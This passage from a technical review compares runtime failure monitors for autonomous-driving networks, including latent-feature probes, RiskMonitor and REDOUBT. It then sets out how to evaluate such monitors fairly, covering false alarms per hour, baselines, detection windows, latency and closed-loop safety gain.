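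In *AutoAgent0* (2026), by contrast, an RSS monitor that requested braking reduced a learned planner's route success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, and a monitor based on how undecided the planner was between candidate paths reduced it to 46.3%. The driving score rose slightly, from 66.7 to 69.5 with the first monitor and 67.6 with the second. Each route was driven only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the 17-point drop in success with the second monitor is large.

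### Foresee: searching for failures instead of warning of them

Naziri and colleagues compared SelfOracle with a motion-based forecaster, but their aim was to help testers find failures. Their tool, Foresee, takes a simulated drive that ended safely and looks for moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian came close to the car's path or could have done so with a small change in the car's speed or direction. It then extracts a few seconds around each of the riskiest moments and reruns them with slight changes, such as a different model of car or a new steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

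To compare ways of choosing these moments, the team replaced the forecaster with SelfOracle, which picked stretches with high reconstruction error, or with random choice. They used 120 routes and two driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, and left out the routes that already ended in failure. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per drive, the average numbers of collisions were:

| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser | TransFuser | Total |
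|---|---|---|---|
| Motion forecast (Foresee) | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |

Foresee found 38% more collisions than SelfOracle and 129% more than random choice. By the study's measures, it was 1.42 times as fast as SelfOracle and 2.49 times as fast as random choice, but with TransFuser its statistical advantage over random choice was very small. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. With TransFuser, picking moments when other road users were nearby produced 34 collisions, though it needed about twice as many clips.

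The test favours motion forecasts over methods that detect unfamiliar images, because the reruns change how nearby vehicles behave. SelfOracle still found 66% more collisions than random choice, which suggests that reconstruction error carries some information about risk even in busy traffic and ordinary weather.

Foresee also examines a drive after it has finished, when the closest approach of every vehicle is already known, whereas a monitor in a moving car has to make its forecast beforehand. The comparison therefore shows which moments are easiest to turn into collisions, but not how often either method would raise a false alarm on the road or how much warning it would give.

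Naziri and colleagues also checked whether simple measurements could identify these moments. They trained a classifier on the lowest TTC, the distance and the relative speed in each encounter. It found 64% to 86% of the encounters that led to a failure when rerun in four of the five scenario types, and 31% in the fifth. Its precision was only 12% to 41%. Some failures came from encounters with a TTC above 30 seconds, which a threshold on TTC alone would have treated as safe.

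## Does access to a planner's internal signals improve failure prediction?

Unlike Apollo, an end-to-end planner turns camera images into a planned path inside one network, so there may be no messages between modules for a monitor to intercept. Engineers can still record the values that the network's layers compute. These internal features contain more detail about the scene than the final path does, so they are a natural place to look for signs of failure. But a monitor that uses them needs white-box access and works only with the planner it was built for.

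In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether a network makes larger errors when its internal features are unfamiliar, whether a small trained classifier can predict failures from those features, and whether the features still help once a monitor has the network's outputs and the vehicle's state.

A signal has standalone value if it predicts failures by itself. It has added value only if it improves a monitor that already uses more accessible signals. For example, moving windscreen wipers predict skidding, but a driver who can already see that the road is wet learns little from them.

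### Two networks and their errors

LaneSegNet draws a map of the nearby lanes from seven camera images. Advani and colleagues matched predicted lanes to real ones and counted a frame as a failure if the average gap between matched lanes exceeded 0.5 metres. They excluded frames without an acceptable match, and in the remaining frames they did not count missed or invented lanes as errors.

The planner VAD converts images from several cameras into a simplified scene of lanes and road users, then into a trajectory, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Advani and colleagues ran VAD on the nuScenes recordings, where it planned six positions over the next three seconds. In their main test, a frame was a failure if those positions were on average more than 2 metres from where the human driver went.

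This measures how much the planner's driving differs from the human's, which does not always indicate misbehaviour. A planner that slows for a junction a little earlier than the human did can be 2 metres off without endangering anyone.

### A density score and a probe

The density score measures how unusual a frame's internal features are, without using failure labels. The software first rescales the features so that they vary by similar amounts in the training data. It then compresses them to 128 numbers, keeping the combinations that vary most. Finally, it fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

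p(z) = Σ w_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k)

score = −ln p(z)

Here z is the compressed frame, and w_k, μ_k and Σ_k are the weight, centre and spread of cluster k. Advani and colleagues used 32 or 64 clusters.

Suppose there is one feature, and the training frames form two equal clusters centred on 0 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new frame at 0 scores 1.6, while a frame at 3 scores 5.4. The second frame scores higher because hardly any training frames are like it, even though it lies at the average of the training data.

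A probe is a small classifier trained on the features of a larger network whose parameters stay fixed. Advani and colleagues ran LaneSegNet and VAD on the training recordings, saved the features and labelled each frame as a failure or not. They then trained the probe to predict the probability of failure from the features. For VAD, the probe used the 512 numbers that the planner uses to represent its own path in relation to other road users and the map.

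For comparison, the team trained similar classifiers without internal features. The one for LaneSegNet used a summary of the lanes the model had drawn, including their length, curvature and confidence. The one for VAD used only 24 numbers: 12 for the planned path, nine for the vehicle's state and three for the driving command, such as a turn.

### Strong alone, but no clear gain when added

The table gives AUROC on validation recordings:

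| What the monitor uses | LaneSegNet, lane error | VAD, path error | VAD, path error or new collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of internal features | 0.729 | not reported | 0.526 |
| Probe on internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.844 |
| Outputs (for VAD, with vehicle state and command) | 0.825 | 0.924 | 0.900 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.890 |

Unfamiliarity predicted failures fairly well for LaneSegNet but was close to chance for VAD. The probes did much better, so the internal features are useful on their own. But the monitors without internal access did better still, and adding the features lowered AUROC slightly in all three tests.

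For LaneSegNet, the change was −0.0135 (95% confidence interval −0.0347 to 0.0080). When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, the average change was +0.0061 (interval −0.0158 to 0.0273). Combining the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs gave a change of +0.0069 (interval −0.0021 to 0.0151). All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a small gain or a small loss. For VAD, the paper reports no clear improvement and shows the intervals only as error bars on a graph of average precision, a measure close to AUPRC.

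The practical difference for LaneSegNet was tiny. After discarding the riskiest fifth of frames, the failure rate among the rest was 32.86% using the score without internal features and 32.78% using the combined score.

The choice of baseline could have reversed the conclusion for VAD. On path errors and new collisions, the internal probe scored 0.844, beating both a monitor given vehicle state and command (0.753) and one given the planned path and command (0.815). A monitor given the state and the path together scored 0.900, probably because the combination reveals inconsistencies, such as a planned path that is too short for the car's current speed.

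A company without access to its planner's weights could therefore still train a good monitor on the planner's outputs and vehicle state, but it would need labelled errors.

### When the monitor receives part of the answer

The VAD comparison may favour the monitor that receives the planned path, because the error is calculated from that path. The monitor does not receive the human driver's path, but it may still predict large errors from simple facts such as speed. If the planned speed is 10% too high at 15 metres per second, the six positions are off by an average of 2.6 metres, which counts as a failure. At 3 metres per second, the average is 0.5 metres. A monitor could therefore score well partly by flagging fast driving.

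A monitor in a real car could also use the planned path, so the comparison is fair, but path error may be unusually easy for such a monitor to predict. Advani and colleagues therefore tested two failures that also depend on information missing from the 24 numbers. In one, the planned path would bring the car within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian. In the other, it would touch the road boundary where the human's path did not.

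| Failure | Internal probe | State, path and command | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 metre of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not tested |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The boundary result is good evidence against the objection. The monitor outperformed the internal probe even without a map, and adding the internal features did not help.

The result for road users is weaker evidence. The two monitors tied, but they may have caught different failures, and the team did not test them together. The monitor without internal access also lacked VAD's predictions of where other road users would go. Those predictions are outputs too and should matter a great deal for this kind of failure.

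### A monitor that mostly detects turns

Advani and colleagues also counted a failure when the planned direction of travel in the last second differed from the human's by more than 10°. The internal probe had an AUROC of 0.910, the monitor with state, path and command had 0.922, and the two combined had 0.925. These scores are less impressive than they look because the driving command alone reached 0.795.

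Direction errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. A monitor can therefore get a high AUROC by recognising turns, even if it cannot tell a good turn from a bad one. Suppose 16 of 800 straight frames and 100 of 200 turning frames are failures. A monitor that scores every turning frame 1 and every straight frame 0 has an AUROC of 0.87. Its AUROC within the turns is 0.5, because it gives all of those frames the same score.

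Similarly, in the audit, all the monitors performed little better than chance on sharply curved paths, where most direction errors occurred. In a related test, which counted sideways errors of more than a metre, the best monitor's AUROC was 0.909 on all paths together but about 0.70 on sharply curved ones. These errors occurred in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on sharply curved ones.

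The confound affects monitors with and without internal access, so it does not explain why internal features added so little. But it means neither kind would help a driver much in deciding which turns to distrust.

### How far the audit's result extends

Advani and colleagues studied two networks and used deliberately simple probes. A larger probe might find patterns that theirs missed. They tried to rule out one version of this problem by training a probe specifically on the output monitor's errors, but that probe also brought no clear improvement.

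Another study's results suggest that the probes may still have been too weak to predict conflicts with other road users. In the audit, a probe on VAD's features for 32 road users had an AUROC of 0.697. RiskMonitor, described below, reached 0.851 using VAD's features for 100 road users, on the same dataset and with a similar one-metre rule. The studies labelled failures differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large.

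The VAD tests also used recorded drives, so the planned path never moved the car. The audit did not include an ensemble or dropout, and it did not test the monitors on a different dataset or in new conditions. Internal features might improve prediction more in those settings if the link between outputs and errors changed.

### RiskMonitor adds outputs to internal features

RiskMonitor predicts whether a planned path will bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested two versions on four planners using nuScenes. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans brought the car that close, which counted as a failure.

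RiskMonitor-T uses only tokens, which are lists of numbers that a planner computes for its own path and for each road user. It learns which road users' tokens matter for the current plan, combines them and calculates a collision probability. RiskMonitor-G uses the planner's outputs as well as the tokens. It calculates the distance between the planned path and each road user's predicted path at six moments, and gives extra weight to the most dangerous road user.

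The team compared both with a fixed rule that checks whether the planned path comes too close to any predicted one. Each cell gives AUROC and average precision:

| Monitor | UniAD | VAD | GenAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on outputs | 0.786 / 0.366 | 0.716 / 0.379 | 0.769 / 0.442 | 0.778 / 0.475 |
| RiskMonitor-T | 0.824 / 0.360 | 0.851 / 0.402 | 0.873 / 0.461 | 0.876 / 0.460 |
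| RiskMonitor-G | 0.903 / 0.618 | 0.907 / 0.510 | 0.903 / 0.560 | 0.908 / 0.546 |

RiskMonitor-T had a clearly higher AUROC than the rule on three planners, but its average precision was not significantly different on any of them. RiskMonitor-G was significantly better than RiskMonitor-T on all four planners by both measures. On UniAD, most of the improvement came from adding the distances.

This result doesn't contradict the audit, because the two studies measured different things. Xiong and colleagues showed that adding outputs to internal features improves failure prediction, while Advani and colleagues tested whether adding internal features to outputs does. Testing the latter with RiskMonitor would require training a version on the distances alone. The fixed rule is a poor substitute for that version because it isn't trained on past failures and gives a score of zero whenever the predicted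 paths stay clear of the plan.

The strongest argument for internal access comes from failures involving road users that the planner did not detect. These made up 10.6% to 20.7% of the failures, and the planner predicts no path for these road users that a monitor could check. RiskMonitor-T still ranked these failures well above ordinary driving, with AUROCs between 0.818 and 0.893, but it was less useful as an alarm. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught only 12.5% of them on UniAD and 51.7% on SparseDrive, its best result. Some of the signal may also come from the setting, such as a crowded street, which the planner's outputs could reveal too.

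Uncertainty scores did poorly on this task. Disagreement among five planners about where the car should end up had an AUROC of only 0.60 on UniAD and 0.63 on VAD, whereas ensembles did well with DAVE-2.

Even RiskMonitor-G raised many false alarms. It caught 34% to 54% of the separate episodes in which a plan became dangerous when it raised one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when it raised one every 30 seconds.

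Xiong and colleagues also let the alarms stop the car in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that recreates camera images from real drives and adds a vehicle on a collision course. UniAD crashed in 63.9% of runs without a monitor, 33.3% with the fixed rule, 26.5% with RiskMonitor-T and 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G. The fixed rule, which uses no internal features, reduced the crash rate by about three quarters as much as RiskMonitor-G did.

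RiskMonitor-T did have a large advantage when a vehicle approached head-on. It reduced the crash rate from 85.2% to 43.6%, compared with 81.6% for the rule and 55.6% for RiskMonitor-G. Tokens may carry useful early information in these cases. But every scenario was dangerous, so the test hardly penalised a monitor for braking too readily. RiskMonitor-T also had a higher false positive rate than RiskMonitor-G in four of the five validation groups.

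### REDOUBT combines unfamiliarity with predicted risk

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used planners' internal features to detect unfamiliar scenes and to predict unsafe plans. It tested four planners on nuPlan, a dataset and simulator for motion planning. Unlike VAD, these planners receive the positions of road users and lanes directly rather than having to find them in camera images.

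REDOUBT uses flow matching to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. A network learns to move random points, step by step, until they are distributed like the planner's features in ordinary scenes. Running the process backwards from a new scene's features gives an estimate of how probable they are. REDOUBT combines this estimate with a confidence score based on the probabilities the planner assigns to its candidate paths.

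The team treated the most common half of the scenario types, which made up 95% of the data, as familiar. REDOUBT separated them from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. REDOUBT can therefore recognise rare scenarios, but this doesn't show that it can predict failures, because a planner may handle a rare scenario well.

A separate network predicts risk. It learns from a score that rises as a path gets close to an obstacle or the edge of the road, so it needs no recorded crashes. The table gives average AUROC in simulations where other traffic reacted to the car:

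| Monitor | At-fault collision | Leaving the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's confidence only | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Risk network only | 0.721 | 0.786 |
| Both | 0.757 | 0.795 |

Here the learned risk score adds predictive value to the confidence score, but the confidence score is a weak output. It leaves out the car's speed and the shape of its path, the two signals that worked well together in the audit. It also isn't trained on risk, so part of the gain may come from training rather than from internal access.

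Wang and colleagues also report that the full system catches 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenarios. They count every unfamiliar scenario as potentially unsafe, even if the car drives through it without a violation. Familiar scenarios with a violation contributed only 1.2 percentage points of the 90.5. The main measure for this test is recall, which would be 100% for a monitor that always raised an alarm.

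### Probes on planners that control the car

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, let the planners drive in CARLA, which avoided one limit of the audit. Their probe gives a risk score to each internal feature vector describing a road user, the car itself or the map, then combines the scores, giving the highest the most weight. It predicts collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and route departures up to two seconds ahead.

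The probe had AUROCs of 0.833 on DriveTransformer, 0.868 on UniAD and 0.853 on VAD. The best of three other monitors measures how much the planner's recent paths and controls have changed, and it had AUROCs of 0.715, 0.751 and 0.810 on the same planners. But at a false positive rate of 5% per frame, the probe warned of clearly more failures only on UniAD (73%, compared with 57%). Both warned of about 50% of failures on DriveTransformer and about 72% on VAD.

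None of the three alternatives was a classifier trained on failures using vehicle state and the planned path, so the experiment does not measure added value in the audit's sense. Another result suggests that such a classifier could do well. When Liang and colleagues removed the features describing the car's motion and plan from the DriveTransformer probe, the share of failures it caught on new routes fell from 68% to 41%. Removing the map features barely changed that share. Much of the useful internal signal therefore concerned the car's motion and plan, which a monitor could partly obtain from the car's speed and planned path.

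## What a fair comparison of monitors requires

An ensemble of ten networks caught 96% of failures in one study and about a quarter in another, probably because the two teams set up their tests differently. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues had already pointed out in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) that researchers usually tested a monitor in one scenario with one metric, both of their own choosing. As a result, nobody could tell which monitor was best or whether any of them was good. The paper proposed testing every monitor on the same datasets and the same network, using the same seven metrics. These rules suit monitors that judge single images, but comparing monitors for a moving car requires several more.

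### Choosing the failure first

A team should define what counts as a failure before it trains any monitor, because the definition can change which monitor performs best. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) compared six monitors for image classifiers in 54 settings. Each setting mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones, which showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or blur, or contained small changes designed to fool the classifier. They tested how well the monitors detected unfamiliar images and how well they detected the classifier's mistakes, and the results differed. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, clearly had the highest recall for mistakes but not for unfamiliar images.

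The team also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes in most settings, because the classifier also got some ordinary images wrong. With altered images, the detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, changing the brightness lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting all the altered images would discard about four correct answers for every mistake prevented.

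The gap is wider in driving, where many of a network's mistakes do no harm.

Many definitions of failure also depend on an arbitrary limit, such as 0.5 metres of lane error. Advani and colleagues tested how much this mattered by rescoring their lane monitors with limits from 0.3 to 0.75 metres. As the limit rose, the share of frames counted as failures fell from 80% to 14%, but the AUROC of the best monitor using internal features stayed between 0.70 and 0.78. A ranking that holds across a range of limits deserves more trust than one that depends on a single limit.

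### Data, labels and access

Henriksson and colleagues require all the monitors in a comparison to watch the same network. Monitors may use the network's internal values only if all of them have access to the same information, and nobody may use the unfamiliar test data to design a monitor. Driving monitors often can't be compared on such equal terms. For example, EvoEye learns from collisions, which an autoencoder trained on safe driving can't do.

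When monitors differ in this way, the team should state how many hours of driving and how many labelled failures each monitor used, and what access it had to the driving network. The team should also try the same number of settings for each monitor, which Grewal and colleagues did not do.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. These labels are a simple way to describe what a monitor needs access to, but they leave out some important differences. For example, the paper lists ensembles under output monitoring, but an ensemble also needs the training data and several rounds of training.

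The test drives must also be separate from the training drives. Neighbouring camera frames are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test images into the training set. Advani and colleagues kept all of VAD's frames from each scene on the same side of the split. Dario and colleagues, who tested monitors for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing, split their training images by runway. On a simulator's closed track, every lap has the same bends, so a test on new laps is weak evidence of how a monitor will perform on new roads.

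### Setting one false alarm rate

Every monitor should have the same target false alarm rate. The team sets each threshold on nominal drives that it did not use for training, then counts false alarms on a separate set of nominal drives, because the thresholds were chosen to keep false alarms low on the first set.

The target should be a number of alarms per hour, because the meaning of a percentage depends on how often the monitor gives a verdict:

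| False alarm rate | One verdict every 0.1 seconds | Every second | Every 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 an hour | 180 an hour | 60 an hour |
| 1% | 360 | 36 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The table counts every window with an alarm separately. A team may prefer to merge neighbouring alarms, since a driver would experience them as one. It should also report how much of the time the alarm was on, because merging would count a constant alarm as a single alarm.

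AUROC can supplement these figures but can't replace them. Henriksson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on images of sunny highways and tested it on foggy highways and city streets. Its AUROC was 1 in both tests, but the scores for city streets were much closer to those for sunny highways than the scores for foggy highways were. A small change in the sunny-highway scores could therefore cause mistakes on city streets while the foggy images remained easy to detect.

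In another test, the team used an image classifier's own confidence to monitor it. The classifier was 91.9% accurate on familiar images, but half of the test images were unfamiliar, and the team counted any answer to those as wrong. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.857, yet it had to reject 77% of all images before accuracy on the rest reached 91.9%.

### How much driving the test needs

It takes a lot of safe driving to confirm a low false alarm rate. If a monitor raises no alarm in n independent safe units, the highest true rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

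p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor raises no alarms in ten safe windows, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. At the same confidence level, a team needs 299 safe windows without an alarm to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

The upper limit on the hourly false-alarm rate is about 3 divided by the number of hours driven without a false alarm. A three-minute lap with no false alarms is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 60 an hour. Showing that the rate is below one an hour takes three hours without a false alarm, or about 4.7 hours if one occurs. These are minimum times, because neighbouring windows are alike and three hours on one short track would test the same few bends 60 times.

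A test with few failures gives only a rough estimate of recall. A monitor that catches all 25 failures in a test could still have a true recall of 89%.

### When an alarm counts as a warning

The detection window should last the same number of seconds for every monitor and recording, and it should end while the car still has time to respond. Its length matters because a longer window catches more failures by chance. If a monitor raises λ false alarms an hour at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a window of T hours is

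1 − e^(−λT)

A monitor that raises 36 alarms an hour at random has a 3% chance of raising at least one in a given three-second window and a 45% chance in a given minute. If any alarm in the minute before a failure counted as a correct prediction, this monitor would seem to predict almost half of the failures.

The team should also cut safe driving into units of the same length as the failure windows, which the MarMot experiments did not do.

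### Anomalies that end safely

If a test contains only safe drives in sunshine and crashes in fog, it cannot distinguish a monitor that predicts crashes from one that detects fog. The test also needs drives in which the fog was harmless. The best way to get them is to vary the strength of each anomaly, so that only some drives end in failure.

Dario and colleagues' runway experiment shows how much these cases matter. They added artificial fog to the images and tested a monitor that checks each image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges. In the heaviest fog, the runway network still gave the right answer on 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected 94% of those. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. Heavy fog may be rare at most airports, but the argument would be a poor one for a car driven on a foggy coast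 every winter.

The team should therefore report false alarms separately for each condition, so that an engineer can weight them by how common each condition is where the car will drive. Suppose a monitor raises 3.6 false alarms an hour in ordinary weather and 60 an hour in harmless rain, and it rains for 10% of the driving time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 60, or about 9.2 an hour, and rain causes almost two thirds of the alarms.

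### Cheap baselines

Every comparison should include a constant alarm and a monitor that raises alarms at random, because both take almost no work to add and can change how a result looks. Dario and colleagues also tested their monitors on 2,212 images without added fog or noise, and the runway network got 20.2% of these wrong. Besides the image check, they used a position check, which rejects images taken outside the intended approach path, and a feature check, which looks for unusual values inside the network. The last column of the table is a calculation of how many errors random rejection would catch at the same rejection rate. All figures are percentages of the whole test set.

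| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position check | 20.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Image check | 19.1 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Feature check | 10.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| All three | 40.8 | 9.7 | 8.2 |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the network's errors, but random rejection would have caught about 40%. Only the feature check did much better than chance. The position check was poor at detecting errors on these images, though it is still useful for enforcing the limits the designers set.

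A comparison of driving monitors also needs baselines that use simple information, such as speed, the planned path or time to collision. Advani and colleagues' strongest monitors used only this kind of information or the network's own outputs.

### Separating a better monitor from a lucky one

A network trained twice on the same data gives slightly different results, because training involves random choices. Researchers should therefore train each monitor several times and report the spread, as Advani and colleagues did for their lane monitor.

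The team should also compare each pair of monitors failure by failure on the same set of failures. Suppose monitor A catches 90 of 100 failures and monitor B catches 84. If A caught everything B did plus six more, a difference at least this one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the monitors were equally good. If A instead caught 13 failures that B missed and B caught 7 that A missed, the chance would be 26%. A table of recalls can't distinguish these cases because the totals are the same.

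This calculation treats the failures as independent, but several failures from one drive may share the same cause. A more cautious method is to draw whole drives at random, with replacement, and recalculate the difference between the monitors each time. Advani and colleagues did this 2,000 times with groups of related frames. If the interval containing the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the test has not shown which monitor is better.

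### Delay on the car's own computer

Any delay shortens the warning. Suppose a monitor averages its last ten scores, at ten frames a second, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 6. If danger makes the score jump from 0 to 10, the average takes seven frames to pass the threshold. With another 0.1 seconds for computation, the alarm comes 0.8 seconds after the danger first appears, by which time a car at 30 miles per hour has travelled about 11 metres. A replay test includes the delay from averaging but leaves out the computation time unless the researchers add it.

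Researchers comparing monitors should measure how long each one takes to process a frame on the computer that will be in the car, while the driving software is running, since a desktop can be many times faster. The slowest frames matter as well as the average, because a frame that takes longer to process than the time between camera frames also delays the frames after it.

### From recordings to cars that respond

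Recordings are convenient for the steps so far, but researchers disagree about how well they represent live driving. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, tests on fixed images disagreed with simulated drives in 44% of 50 scenarios for one steering network and 34% for another. In the later study, the researchers used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation to look for conditions in which engineers could rely on fixed images alone. They found none in which the two kinds of test agreed with a probability above 71%.

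Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the earlier study and objected to two parts of its method. The earlier study averaged the steering error over the whole drive, which can hide a large error just before a failure. It also took the correct angles from an autopilot that followed a different path and so received different images. Stocco and colleagues looked only at the moments before each failure and took the correct angle from the most similar training image.

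With these changes, the two kinds of test agreed in simulation in 94% of cases for one network and 100% for the other. On a small radio-controlled car, they agreed in 83% and 86% of cases. When the team averaged over whole drives instead, tests on fixed images missed 11 of 18 simulated failures for the first network and 9 of 18 for the second. With the new method, they missed two for the first and none for the second.

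This supports using short windows before each failure, as most monitor studies already do. But the team needed the time of each failure to choose those windows, and a monitor on the road doesn't have that information. Each result also comes from only 36 stretches of driving. Replay is therefore a reasonable way to narrow down a list of monitors, but the remaining ones need a test in which their alarms affect the car.

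The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a test in which researchers run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the failures it avoided and its unnecessary interventions. The test should also include a monitor that intervenes equally often but at random, to account for the effect of braking alone.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, provide three measures for the results:

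safety gain = average of (S with monitor − S without monitor)

residual hazard = average of (S with perfect perception − S with monitor)

availability cost = average of (M without monitor − M with monitor)

S measures the safety of what happens after each prediction, and M measures progress on the task, such as the time the car spends moving. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard without a monitor.

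Dario and colleagues use a simple version based on counts. For n units, safety gain is TP/n, residual hazard is FN/n and availability cost is FP/n. Suppose 50 of 1,000 windows precede a failure, and a monitor raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Its safety gain is 0.04, its residual hazard 0.01 and its availability cost 0.095. These figures follow from recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, so in a replay test they only present the same information more clearly.

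They become more informative when the car responds. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an automatic braking system and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They disturbed the camera images with effects such as smoke and sun flare in 53 runs. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast dropped too far or if an object appeared implausibly suddenly. The team scored it by whether it detected the pedestrian detector's mistakes, then by whether it prevented accidents:

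| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor detected about three quarters of the mistakes and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of frames. But it prevented only about half of the eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time.

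The loss was large because an alarm ended the run, so a single false alarm could eliminate all the remaining frames. If false alarms occurred at random on 6.5% of frames, the car would stop after about 15 of the 220 frames on average. A gentler response, such as slowing down until the alarm cleared, would probably have made the loss much smaller. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which a real car cannot do, so the measured safety gain may be too high.

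### Why one protocol cannot suit every use

Guerin and colleagues think it is unrealistic to evaluate safety-critical monitors without considering both the application and the network. One reason is that a false alarm can itself be dangerous. They tested a monitor for drones that must make an emergency landing in a city. The monitor examines possible landing areas more closely and rejects any that seem to contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

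The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 when scored by how well it rejected unsafe areas, but only 0.108 when scored by how much safer the final landing place was. The second score was lower because the monitor sometimes rejected a good area when there was no other safe choice. A monitor that makes a car brake to a halt in a fast lane could have the same problem.

The consequences of a false alarm can also vary widely within a single vehicle. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an alarm can start a recording, exclude one of several perception networks, switch to a simpler system without AI, call a remote operator or trigger an emergency stop. One of its sensor setups produces about 33 gigabytes of data per kilometre, so a false alarm that records 100 metres of driving uses 3.3 gigabytes of storage. At 36 false alarms an hour, that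 is manageable, but if each one triggered an emergency stop, the car would stop every 100 seconds and be unusable.

These consequences also determine how precise alarms must be. If a correct alarm brings a benefit B and a false one causes a loss L, raising alarms is worthwhile on average when precision is above L / (B + L). If the benefit is 99 times the loss, as it might be when an alarm triggers a recording of a rare failure, precision only has to exceed 1%. If the two are equal, it has to exceed 50%. F3 applies the same fixed weights in both cases.

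Researchers can keep the rest of the protocol and report recall at several false alarm rates, for instance 0.1, 1, 10 and 36 an hour. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of failures at 36 false alarms an hour but only 20% at one an hour, while another catches 70% and 60% at those rates. The first is better for starting recordings, and the second is better for calling a remote operator. Even one false alarm an hour would probably be too many for emergency stops.
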